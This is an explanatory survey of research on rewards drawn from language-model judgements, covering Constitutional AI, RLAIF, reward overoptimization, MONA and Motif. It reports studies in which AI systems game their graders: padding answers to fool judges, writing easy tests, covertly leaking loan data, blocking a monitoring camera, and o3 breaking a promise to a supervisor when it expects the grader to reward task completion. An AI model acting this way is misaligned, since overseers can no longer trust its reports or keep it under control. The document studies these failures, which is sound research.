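Another world has only two routes to the exit. One requires breaking ten vases, which GPT-3.5 scored at −3 each, and the other requires killing a person, which it scored at −10. The vases total −30, so the reward favours killing the person. Because the scale stops at −10, breaking just four vases is penalised more than killing someone.

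Wang worked around this by also asking GPT-3.5 to compare whole runs. Every ten episodes, it chose the better of two past runs based on what had happened in them, and the agent's estimates for the actions in that run rose slightly. GPT-3.5 preferred breaking the vases to killing the person, and the agent eventually stopped taking the route that killed the person. The prompt had to say that this was a hypothetical scenario in which one or the other would happen, because otherwise GPT-3.5 refused to answer. The agent could actually have stayed where it was and harmed nothing, but the reward of 100 for reaching the exit made that unattractive.

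In a third world, which tested manners, the agent learned to shower and change clothes only when the prompt described a private place. Wang also asked 15 people to score the events used in the experiments. GPT-3.5's scores fell within the range of theirs except for eating in public, which GPT-3.5 had scored as eating in a restaurant, while some of the people had thought of public transport.

### The robot, the fruit and the cat

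Whittingham's *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback on Alignment with Human Values* covers the whole process of distilling a language model's judgement into a reward in one small experiment, done in four weeks on a budget of about $100. It is a minimal demonstration published on the author's own website, but it reports every step.

A robot has to reach a piece of fruit in a simulated home of 14 by 12 squares. A cat sits roughly on the straight line between them, and if the robot moves over it, the cat dies and leaves a bloodstain. A run ends when the robot faces the fruit or after 100 steps. The original reward for reaching the fruit at step t was

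1 − 0.9 × t/100

and everything else earned nothing. After about a million training runs, the robot found the fruit 99.0 per cent of the time and the cat survived 37.6 per cent of the time.

Whittingham then recorded 10,000 runs of this robot and sent the pictures from each one to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. In the prompt, Whittingham described the robot as a domestic helper and asked what happened, whether the robot's actions aligned with human values and why, and finally for a plain yes or no. The prompt did not mention the cat. The 10,000 judgements cost $20 in total.

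| GPT-4o-mini's answer | Cat alive | Cat dead |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with human values | 3,748 | 188 |
| Not aligned | 12 | 6,052 |

GPT-4o-mini approved 188 of the 6,240 runs in which the cat died, or 3.0 per cent. It often mistook the bloodstain for a spill that the robot was trying to clean up. The neighbouring pictures clearly showed a cat turning into a stain, and Whittingham thinks a human supervisor would not have made this error. Some of the 12 false alarms were about the robot dropping objects that weren't visible.

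Asking GPT-4o-mini about every training run would have cost thousands of dollars, so Whittingham trained a reward model on its answers. This network takes a simplified map of where the robot, fruit and cat are at each step, and outputs a number f between 0 and 1. On 2,000 runs held back from training, it matched GPT-4o-mini's answer 97.6 per cent of the time.

That figure measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini, even where GPT-4o-mini is wrong. According to the table, a program that only detected dead cats would have matched GPT-4o-mini 98.0 per cent of the time. Whittingham suspects that the network learned something close to this by detecting when the robot and the cat overlap. If so, distillation may have removed some of the errors, because the simplified map contains no bloodstain to misread.

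The new reward combined the two goals:

- If f is 0.5 or less, the reward is 0.
- If f is above 0.5 and the robot reaches the fruit at step t, the reward is 1 − c × t/100.
- If f is above 0.5 and time runs out, the reward is a small number R.

In the final version, c was 0.8 and R was 0.1. A robot that reaches the fruit in 12 steps by crushing the cat gets 0, assuming the reward model detects the harm. One that takes 17 steps to go around the cat gets 0.864, and one that wanders harmlessly until time runs out gets 0.1. Finishing faster therefore can't make up for crushing the cat, whereas in Wang's grid a large enough task reward could outweigh any harm.

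The reward R gives a robot that fails to find the fruit a reason to spare the cat anyway. Whittingham first set R to only 0.01, with c at 0.9, fearing that the robot would otherwise wait for time to run out. In the second round, R rose to 0.1 and c fell to 0.8, which guarantees a reward of at least 0.2 for reaching the fruit, however late.

| | Original reward | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
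| Cat survives | 37.6% | 93.6% | 96.9% |
| Robot finds fruit | 99.0% | 89.9% | 94.1% |
| Average steps | 11.5 | 20.7 | 17.2 |

The robot's task success rate fell by about 5 percentage points, and the cat's survival rate rose by 59. The runs got longer partly because of the detours and partly because the robot sometimes hesitated near the cat. It still killed the cat in 3.1 per cent of runs, and Whittingham does not consider it safe.

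The result also depended on a few words in the prompt. When an earlier version asked whether the robot's actions "violate human values" instead of whether they "align with" them, GPT-4o-mini gave negative feedback on almost every run. The labels therefore didn't separate good runs from bad ones and were useless for training. Researchers working on NetHack agents ran into prompt sensitivity too.

Instructions affect some language models' judgements more than others'. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) tested how models judge people who help or refuse to help others. Extra instructions drastically changed the judgements of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro but hardly affected those of Qwen 2.5 7B. Developers of chat models sometimes write instructions as a list of principles, called a constitution.

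*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) showed, however, that training a model on its own comparisons of moral arguments can make its moral decisions more consistent without making them better. In the experiments, a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family generated arguments about moral dilemmas from assigned ethical viewpoints, compared them in pairs and was trained on the results.

### Learning common sense from demonstrations

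A reward for common sense doesn't have to come from a language model. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, learned one by watching experts. They assume that the reward for any task is a sum:

total reward = task reward + common-sense reward

The task reward differs for each task and is assumed to be known. For a household robot, it might check whether the floor is clean. The common-sense reward is the same for every task and covers behavior such as handling fragile objects with care, saving electricity and closing cupboard doors. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had already split the reward this way and showed that a learner can identify the shared part if it can choose the tasks and watch what a person does in each.

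Glazer and colleagues train two things in turn. A classifier tries to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, using

D = exp(f + r) / (exp(f + r) + π)

where r is the task reward for a step, f is the common-sense reward it is learning, and π is the probability that the agent would have taken that action. D is the classifier's estimate that the step came from the expert. If f + r is 0 and π is 0.25, for example, D is 0.8. The agent then trains on r + f, which pushes it towards behaviour that looks like the expert's.

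They tested this on a simulated robot arm that closes drawers and presses buttons. "Common sense" here meant only moving the arm at a certain speed or making actions of a certain size. The experts were agents trained on a hand-written reward for this behavior, so the experiments test whether the method can recover a reward that somebody already knows how to write.

When Glazer and colleagues learned a reward from a single task, the agent trained alongside the classifier picked up the expert's speed, but a new agent trained from scratch on that reward did not, even on the same task. The correlation between the learned reward and the true one was only 0.18.

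Showing the method the experts' behaviour with five different target positions for one task helped only on that task. New agents reached 82 to 93 per cent of the right speed on that task and 20 to 50 per cent on others. When the method was shown six tasks, the correlation rose to 0.88 on a task it had never seen. A new agent on that unseen task averaged a speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for an agent without the common-sense reward, and it still succeeded 98.9 per cent of the time.

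Demonstrations of one task are not enough because too many rewards fit them. Suppose a robot watches someone fetch fruit from the kitchen and never sees them enter the bathroom. A reward that forbids entering the bathroom fits this demonstration as well as one that doesn't, and only demonstrations of a different task, such as cleaning the bathroom, can distinguish the two. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem with learned safety rules, which typically end up forbidding everything the expert didn't do, and they also solve it by using several tasks.

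Training the reward and the agent together creates a second difficulty. At each step, the reward only has to improve the current agent. By the end, that agent already behaves much like the expert, so the final reward is not guaranteed to work for training a new agent from scratch.

Demonstrations can only teach norms that affect what the expert does, whereas GPT-4o-mini objected to the cat's death without having seen a demonstration of anyone avoiding the cat. But the reward model that Whittingham distilled from GPT-4o-mini's answers had also learned from a single task. Whittingham warns that if the home had a dog too, the robot might not avoid harming the dog, because it had only learned to protect cats.

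## Training chat models on a language model's preferences (2022 to 2026)

Whittingham's reward model had to deal with only one kind of harm, but a chat model's reward has to cover insults, burglary, poisons and any other harm that users might ask for. Developers first got this coverage from tens of thousands of human labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) replaced the human labels about harm with labels from a language model.

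### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote a constitution of 16 short principles. One is to choose the less harmful of two replies, the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. Training starts from a chat model that human feedback has already made helpful, even with harmful requests.

In the first stage, this model answers a prompt written to provoke a bad answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then prompt it to criticise its answer against a randomly chosen principle and to rewrite it. They repeat both steps four times for each prompt and train a fresh model on the rewritten answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. Reinforcement learning then starts from a better model and needs less trial and error.

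In the second stage, the distillation, the new model writes two replies to each provoking prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, receives a multiple-choice question containing a randomly chosen principle and both replies. The probabilities it assigns to answers A and B become the label for that comparison. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They then trained the chat model against that reward model.

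The label y in the cross-entropy loss can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the feedback model gives a 70 per cent probability that reply A is better, the loss is smallest when the reward model also predicts 0.7. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the two rewards then differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With a label of 1, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so there is no such limit. The graded labels gave much better results than labels rounded to 0 or 1.

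Letting the feedback model reason step by step before answering made it more accurate on test questions. But the reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a reward gap of about 4.6, while a label of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of 0.4. Without the limit, the chat models learned to give more extreme replies.

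Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the people who judged the models had different instructions from the people who supplied the human labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who did the labeling. The labelers had picked the more harmless reply, which could be a refusal to discuss the subject. The judges were told that when two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection over one that dodged the question. Bai and colleagues think this change probably lowered the score of the model trained on human labels.

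AI feedback also has the advantage that a developer can change the standard the feedback model applies by rewriting a few sentences and running the model again, instead of collecting new human labels. Somebody still has to choose the sentences. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way, and they recommend that a larger group of stakeholders do it in future.

### AI labels against human labels

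Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human labels with a language model's labels more directly in *RLAIF*. They trained a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, once with human labels and once with labels from a large version of PaLM 2. People then judged the results.

| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
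| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The labeller here was much larger than the model being trained, so the gain might have come mostly from learning from a stronger model rather than from preferences. Lee and colleagues tested this on summaries, using a labeller the same size as the model. People still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent with the large labeller.

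*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger support for the objection in a recipe that was then common. Developers first trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then improved it with preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. Almost all of the improvement in the second step came from GPT-4 being a stronger teacher than GPT-3.5. Training a model only to imitate GPT-4's answers worked better than the existing two-step recipes.

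The two results are compatible. Lee and colleagues' starting model had learned from summaries that people wrote, so the training did not leave a stronger model's answers unused. The objection is also weaker for robots and game-playing agents. GPT-4 can write the answer that a chat model should imitate, but a language model that can tell whether a robot ran over a cat may be unable to steer the robot.

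### When the score rises and quality falls

Bai and colleagues found that training for too long against the reward model made their chat models worse. Some became too harsh, and others added the same comforting phrases, such as "you are valued", to most answers to provocative prompts, whether or not they fitted the question. These phrases had presumably appeared often in good replies in the comparisons, and the chat model could easily add them to any reply.

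Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had measured this effect two months earlier in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the thousands of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the true reward. They used its labels on comparisons to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

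They tracked how far each policy had moved from its starting point using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. To compute it, take a reply from the new policy and divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. KL is the average logarithm of that ratio. With d = √KL, the true reward followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

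Best-of-n involves no training. The model generates n replies, and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α determines the early gain, and β determines how quickly that gain turns into a loss.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. Picking the best of 6 replies raises the true reward by about 0.74, and picking the best of 150 raises it by 1, which is the peak. Picking the best of 22,000 raises it by only 0.75, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. The extra replies mostly create more chances for the proxy to overrate a reply.

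Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak in true reward. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not increase the true reward at a given distance. Raising the peak therefore required a more accurate reward model, and the penalty could only stop the policy from going past the peak.

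These curves date from 2022 and cover small models and one artificial true reward, and their constants don't apply to today's systems. The underlying problem remains, even in systems that skip the small reward model and have a large language model grade each answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check answers against a reference solution. One training run collapsed because the policy stopped solving the problems and wrote only an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge often marked as correct. Several widely used models made the same mistake when judging answers, sometimes accepting a single colon.

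Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey such failures in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, including failures of grading by rubric, where the judge works through a list of criteria. They describe any such reward as compressing the many things people care about into one number, so that many different replies get the same number. A valid proof and an invented one can both pass, and training favours whichever is easier to produce. With AI feedback, they argue, the number compresses another model's approximation of human values, so the policy can learn to exploit that model's blind spots and match its taste in language.

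A rubric lets people see the criteria and notice what is missing, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling whether a reply meets a criterion or only appears to. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, including one in which the model evaluates itself. Language models trained in these games often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

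### Reading the reward from a model's own scores

A distilled reward model also goes out of date as the policy changes, because it learned from replies that an early version of the policy wrote. Lee and colleagues tried training without one. They asked the labelling model to rate each summary from 1 to 10 and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each, so that 60 per cent on an 8 and 40 per cent on a 9 gives 8.4. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from the version with a distilled reward model 60 per cent of the time, when both versions used labelling models of the same size. The method calls the language model for every reply during training, which is practical for summaries but not for the NetHack agents.

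Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, went further and used no rating question at all. Before a language model picks its next word, it computes a score, called a logit, for every word it knows (strictly for every token, a word or part of a word). Write Q(s, a) for the score of word a after text s. The model turns these scores into probabilities by

P(a after s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / exp(V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, b))

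and the sum runs over all words b. Li and colleagues read Q as an estimate of future reward. In a standard version of reinforcement learning that also values some randomness, the estimate for a word equals its immediate reward plus the value V of the text that results. Turning this round gives the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

where s′ is the text with the new word added. Any language model that predicts the next word therefore already contains a reward function, and nobody has to collect a single preference label to get it. In the experiments this reward predicted preferences better than asking a model to act as judge, and it could also beat reward models trained specially for the purpose. Li and colleagues also proved that training on it improves the guarantee on the policy's error compared with the original model.

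The formula has a close connection with potential-based shaping. Since Q(s, a) is the logarithm of the word's probability plus V(s), the reward equals

log P(a after s) + V(s) − V(s′)

When the rewards are summed over a whole reply, all the V terms cancel except the first and last, as the potentials did for the bicycle. If V is zero once the reply has ended, the total is the logarithm of the reply's probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The total reward therefore ranks replies to the same prompt by the probability the model assigns them. It can bring out judgements that training has put into the model's predictions, but it provides no independent check on them.

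Such a check is sometimes necessary. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) compares a chat model's probabilities with a separate reward model's scores. In one example, the chat model gave a fairly high probability to advice on how to groom trafficking victims. The reward model's training data included that kind of harm, and it scored the reply at −1.95. In another example, the reward model was at fault. Its training data did not include environmental harm, and it gave 3.91 to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals, more than the 3.48 it gave to a harmless reply elsewhere.

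They propose sending people the replies on which the two models disagree most. For each reply to a prompt, the measure of conflict is

| (r − mean r) / spread of r − (log P − mean log P) / spread of log P |

where r is the reward, P is the chat model's probability for the reply, and the means and spreads (standard deviations) come from a sample of replies to that prompt. A reply whose reward is two spreads above average and whose log-probability is one spread below average scores 3. People label the highest-scoring replies, and the reward model trains on their labels. This puts scarce human attention where at least one model is likely to be wrong. It can't find errors that both models make with equal confidence, and models that learned from similar text will share some of those.

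### Approval now and harm later

Even an accurate record of people's approval can be a myopic reward if they give it before they see the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a chat model that advises customers in an online shop. The customer needs a product with a certain feature, but the shop's information doesn't always show whether a product has it. In the usual method, the rater scores the conversation as soon as it ends. The rater gives a confident yes a better score than an admission that the information is missing, and can't tell that the model made up the yes.

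Training on these immediate ratings made the assistant more misleading. Customers became more satisfied but benefited less. The rater has to predict whether the advice will turn out well, and most of the information for that prediction comes from the assistant, so the assistant can raise its rating by making the rater more optimistic.

Liang and colleagues had the rater wait to give a score until a language model had simulated the customer buying the product, taking it home and discovering whether it has the feature. With both training algorithms they tried, the resulting assistants served customers better than those trained on immediate ratings. In a study with human participants, people who dealt with the new assistants also made better purchases and regretted them less often.

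Here the language model uses its common sense to predict consequences, and the rating comes afterwards. This works well in the shop because the relevant consequence comes quickly and is easy to simulate. Bad medical or financial advice may take years to cause harm, and a simulation that omits that harm gives the same reward as an immediate rating.

A reward that covers more future steps also gives the agent more room to plan. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses plans that earn reward over several steps in ways the overseer doesn't understand. In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a programming task, then writes a program and is rewarded when the program passes those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the final reward back to the first step, so the model learns to write tests that are easy to pass.

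The method deliberately makes the agent myopic by training it at each step only on that step's reward, as if the discount factor γ were 0. That reward includes the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the step will be later.

Suppose the overseer gives thorough tests 0.7 and weak ones 0.5, and the program later earns 0.6 with thorough tests and 1 with weak ones. An ordinary agent with γ = 1 totals 1.3 for thorough tests and 1.5 for weak ones, so it writes weak tests even though the overseer prefers thorough ones. Under MONA, the agent compares only 0.7 with 0.5 at the first step, so it writes thorough tests.

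The other two experiments used loan applications, where the model could covertly pass on information about an applicant despite a rule against using it, and a small grid world, where an agent could block the camera monitoring it. Ordinary training led to the multi-step trick in all three settings, while MONA avoided it. MONA doesn't prevent tricks that pay off within a single step. It also rules out good strategies whose first step the overseer doesn't see the value of, so the agent's foresight is limited to the overseer's. If the overseer is a language model, its common sense about consequences must be good enough for planning.

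In RLHS, Liang and colleagues extended the shop assistant's myopic reward to cover later consequences. Farquhar and colleagues instead shortened the agent's horizon in MONA and used approval that accounts for long-term consequences.

### Models that aim at the grader

The training data of a capable chat model includes a good deal of text about how developers train chat models. The model may come to reason about its grader, the process that scores its answers, and adjust its behaviour to suit that grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. When they asked one model for a random odd number and left a stray note in the prompt about a grader that rewards even numbers, the model reasoned about the grader and answered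 4.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model can hack out of narrow habit, for instance by marking every difficult test to be skipped, without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, which makes it hard to detect. Stating in the prompt what the grader rewards is an unreliable way to detect it, because models often treat this as a test. For example, when the grader's stated criteria conflicted with what the user wanted, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

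Højmark and colleagues changed the beliefs through training instead. They wrote fictional news articles, papers and textbooks and trained two copies of the same model on them. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy they swapped the two preferences. Their measure is

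grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy)

A single copy would prove little, since a model that writes more comprehensions after reading about them may do so only because the text mentioned them, or because it inferred that users like them too.

They applied this to successive versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On questions of coding style, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, which it later needed to finish the task. The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke its promise.

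| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise nearly as often before it was given any documents as it did in the 87 per cent condition, so the main change came from documents in which the grader rewards honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because honesty comes up often in both. The difference between 87 and 9 per cent still shows that the late version could keep its promise, and that whether it did depended largely on what it had learned about the grader.

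Two checks support the measure. Højmark and colleagues trained models to flatter one party, either users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and the gap on short programming tasks was always largest for that party. They also measured a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model, based on Kimi K2.5, had picked up hacking less strongly, and its gap changed far less.

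The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The training had not made the model more reward-seeking. This replication, by one person on one model, counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always has this effect, but it doesn't overturn the o3 result or explain what was different about o3's training.

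One candidate is the variety of training tasks. *Physics of RL* sets out a toy model in which each attempt at a task uses either reasoning about reward or a skill specific to that task. Training makes whichever approach scores better more common. With a single task, the specific skill can easily become dominant, even if reasoning about reward would have worked as well in the end. With many tasks, learning to guess what the grader rewards on one task helps on the others more than a task-specific skill does. In simulations, enough variety made reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at the start.

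That result holds only if reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. A commenter on the essay pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so variety should favour useful general skills too.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops this kind of argument into a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test whether variety has the same effect outside the toy model.

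Højmark and colleagues point out that reward-seeking also complicates a standard fix. When a policy has learned the wrong aim, developers usually add situations in which that aim scores badly, as Glazer and colleagues did when they added tasks to separate common sense from coincidence. But a policy that aims at the grader's approval scores well in every added situation if it correctly predicts what the grader will approve.

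## From prompting a language model for rewards to distilling its preferences (2023)

A language model can judge a chat model's replies directly because they are already text, but a game-playing agent's moves must first be described in words. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a program describes each run, GPT-3 answers a yes-or-no question about the description, and the answer serves directly as the agent's reward.

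### A prompt as the reward function

The prompt has four parts:

- a description of the task
- the user's objective, as a phrase or a few examples
- a description of what happened in this run
- a question asking whether the run meets the objective

A small program searches the answer for "Yes" or "No" and gives the agent a reward of 1 or 0. If it finds neither, training skips that run. The user writes the objective once, and during training only the description of the run changes.

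The simplest test was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer, but people often reject offers they find unfair, and they differ on what counts as unfair. Kwon and colleagues trained an agent to respond on behalf of simulated users, such as one who rejects anything under 30 per cent. The prompt gave either ten decisions marked as right or wrong or one decision with a short explanation, but never stated the rule itself.

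With ten examples, a small neural network trained on the same decisions did about as well as GPT-3. With one example and an explanation of it, GPT-3 stayed accurate, but the network, which couldn't use the explanation, got worse. Removing the explanation lowered the accuracy of GPT-3's labels by about 32 per cent on average.

In the matrix games, which include the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose between two actions and a table gives their payoffs. Here the prompt named a well-known objective, such as the greatest total payoff or equal payoffs, and gave no examples. When Kwon and colleagues shuffled which actions led to which payoffs, GPT-3 became less accurate for most objectives. They suspect that its training data included the standard versions of these games.

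Correct labels can still reward a bad outcome if the objective allows it. In the version of Chicken used in the experiments, the four outcomes give the players 2 and 2, 1 and 3, 3 and 1, or 0 and 0. An agent rewarded for equality can earn full reward when both players get 0, because that outcome is as equal as 2 and 2.

In the longest task, the agent negotiated over books, hats and balls for up to 100 steps. The agent had to learn a style, such as stubborn or competitive, from three example negotiations with explained answers. The table gives averages over all objectives. The baseline is a network trained on the same examples or, for the matrix games, GPT-3 with no objective in the prompt.

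| Task | Correct labels, GPT-3 | Correct labels, baseline | Agent accuracy, GPT-3 | Agent accuracy, baseline | Agent accuracy, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 67% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 19% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 90% | 50% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

In the matrix games, the agents scored higher than GPT-3's labels because the labels were held to a stricter standard. Several outcomes can meet an objective, and GPT-3's answer counted as wrong if it included any incorrect ones, while an agent only has to find one correct outcome.

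Kwon and colleagues knew the true reward in these tests because they had written it. They also ran a pilot study in which ten people each chose a negotiating style, such as polite or ambitious, and labelled three example negotiations. On average, the participants rated agents trained on their labels 3.72 out of 5 for matching the style, and agents trained on the reversed labels 1.56. This small study covered the case the method is meant for, where nobody has a formula for the true reward.

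### Rewarding suggested goals

An agent that gets only a yes or no at the end of a run can't tell which of its steps were good. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins et al., 2023) gives rewards during the run instead. Its method, ELLM, is for agents that have no task yet and should learn generally useful behaviour first. Researchers often give such agents an intrinsic reward for reaching anything new, but most new things are useless. A household robot, for example, could earn rewards forever by trying new arrangements of the furniture.

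The main test was Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Du and colleagues made exploration harder by letting the agent combine verbs and nouns freely, which gave it 260 possible actions, including drinking a furnace. At each step, a program describes what the agent sees and carries, and Codex, an OpenAI language model, suggests goals such as "chop tree". Another program describes what the agent has just done. A smaller language model turns the description and each goal into lists of numbers, or vectors, and the reward depends on how closely they match:

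reward = the highest cosine similarity between the description and any goal, if it exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the threshold is 0.9, an agent that chops a tree earns a reward of about 1 when "chop tree" is among the goals, and nothing when the closest goal has a similarity of only 0.6. The agent can earn a reward for each goal only once per episode. Without that rule, the agents kept repeating a few easy goals.

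ELLM's agents unlocked about 6 of the game's achievements per episode. Agents rewarded for novelty unlocked fewer than 3, and an agent with exact rewards for every sensible goal unlocked 9. About 65 per cent of Codex's suggestions were sensible and possible at the time. Another 16 per cent, such as mining grass, went against common sense, but these made up 32 per cent of the goals for which agents earned a reward. Most goals that are impossible, or that need something the agent doesn't have, drop out because the agent can't achieve them, but it can still attack a plant and earn a reward for it.

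Omissions did more lasting damage. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone, so the agent got no reward for learning a skill that later ones depend on.

In a second test, a simulated robot tidied rooms, and a language model answered whether each object belonged in each place. Its answers were correct for 88 to 94 per cent of wrong places but only 50 to 88 per cent of right places, depending on the room. Some disagreements were matters of taste, such as whether a vase belongs on the living-room table. The agents succeeded most often in the two rooms where the model's answers were most accurate.

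Matching a description to a goal is also cruder than having a language model judge it. Zheng and colleagues later tried a low-compute variant of ELLM on NetHack that adds up the vectors of the individual words. It worked well for ordinary goals. But two agents behaved almost identically when one's goal was to collect gold and not kill monsters and the other's was the reverse. The two goals contain nearly the same words. A language model that read the whole instruction and labelled messages as helpful or unhelpful produced two clearly different agents.

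### The cost of asking

Each of Du and colleagues' queries took 0.02 seconds, so querying the model at every step of a 5-million-step training run would have taken about 27 hours and cost thousands of dollars. They avoided this by storing and reusing answers. Kwon and colleagues had limited access to GPT-3, so they asked all the questions for their two simplest tasks in advance.

A NetHack agent trains for 400 times as many steps, far too many to query the language model at each one. Asking once per game would require far fewer queries, but winning a game takes tens to hundreds of thousands of steps. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a record of a whole game would not fit into the model's input. Even if it did, the agent would have to work out from one answer at the end which steps had mattered.

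### Motif's labels

In Motif, Klissarov and colleagues made all the language model queries before training the agent instead of during training. NetHack displays a short message on 10 to 20 per cent of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" The language model compares pairs of these messages and judges which event is more promising, without seeing the map or choosing which keys to press. A small network then learns to reproduce these judgements.

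To collect messages, they trained ten agents on the game score for 1 billion steps each and recorded 100 games after every 100 million steps, so the recordings contain both clumsy and competent play. They drew 500,000 pairs from about 10 million recorded screens. They did not record the agents' actions or rewards.

The labeller was Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The prompt first asks the model for information about NetHack. It then tells the model to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. After analysing both messages, the model answers with the first, the second or neither. If a program can't find one of these answers in the model's output, it queries the model once more and discards the pair if that also fails. Two identical messages count as "neither" without a query.

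Letting the language model abstain matters because in many pairs neither option is better. Llama labeled neither as better when it compared a blank message with "It's solid stone", which appears when the agent walks into rock. Forcing a choice would have added a random label.

Llama's reasoning was not always sound. It preferred a message mentioning "a staircase up here" and a helmet to the one about solid stone, partly because a staircase suggests a way deeper into the dungeon, but in NetHack that message means the staircase leads up. The helmet may still justify the label, but the reward network learns only from the label, so it will tend to assign higher rewards to similar messages regardless of Llama's reasoning.

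Labelling 100,000 pairs takes about 72 hours on one graphics processor, according to the estimates Klissarov and colleagues published with their code. At that rate, the full 500,000 would take about 360 hours on one processor, or roughly two days on eight. The labels can then be reused for any number of training runs and tasks in the same game.

### From labels to a reward

The reward network gives each message m a number r(m). It learns with the Bradley-Terry formula and the usual cross-entropy loss. When Llama answers "neither" to a pair of messages a and b, the label y is one half and the loss becomes

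−½ [log P(a preferred to b) + log P(b preferred to a)]

The loss for an abstention is smallest, at about 0.69, when the two messages have equal rewards, and rises to about 1.13 when their rewards differ by 2. Keeping abstentions in the training data, rather than discarding them, therefore trains the network to give the two messages similar rewards.

After training the network, Klissarov and colleagues rescale its rewards to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then apply a threshold ε and divide by a count:

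intrinsic reward = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. The threshold is the median, so the lower half of the rewards become 0. Finally, they add the reward for the task itself:

total reward = α₁ × intrinsic reward + α₂ × task reward

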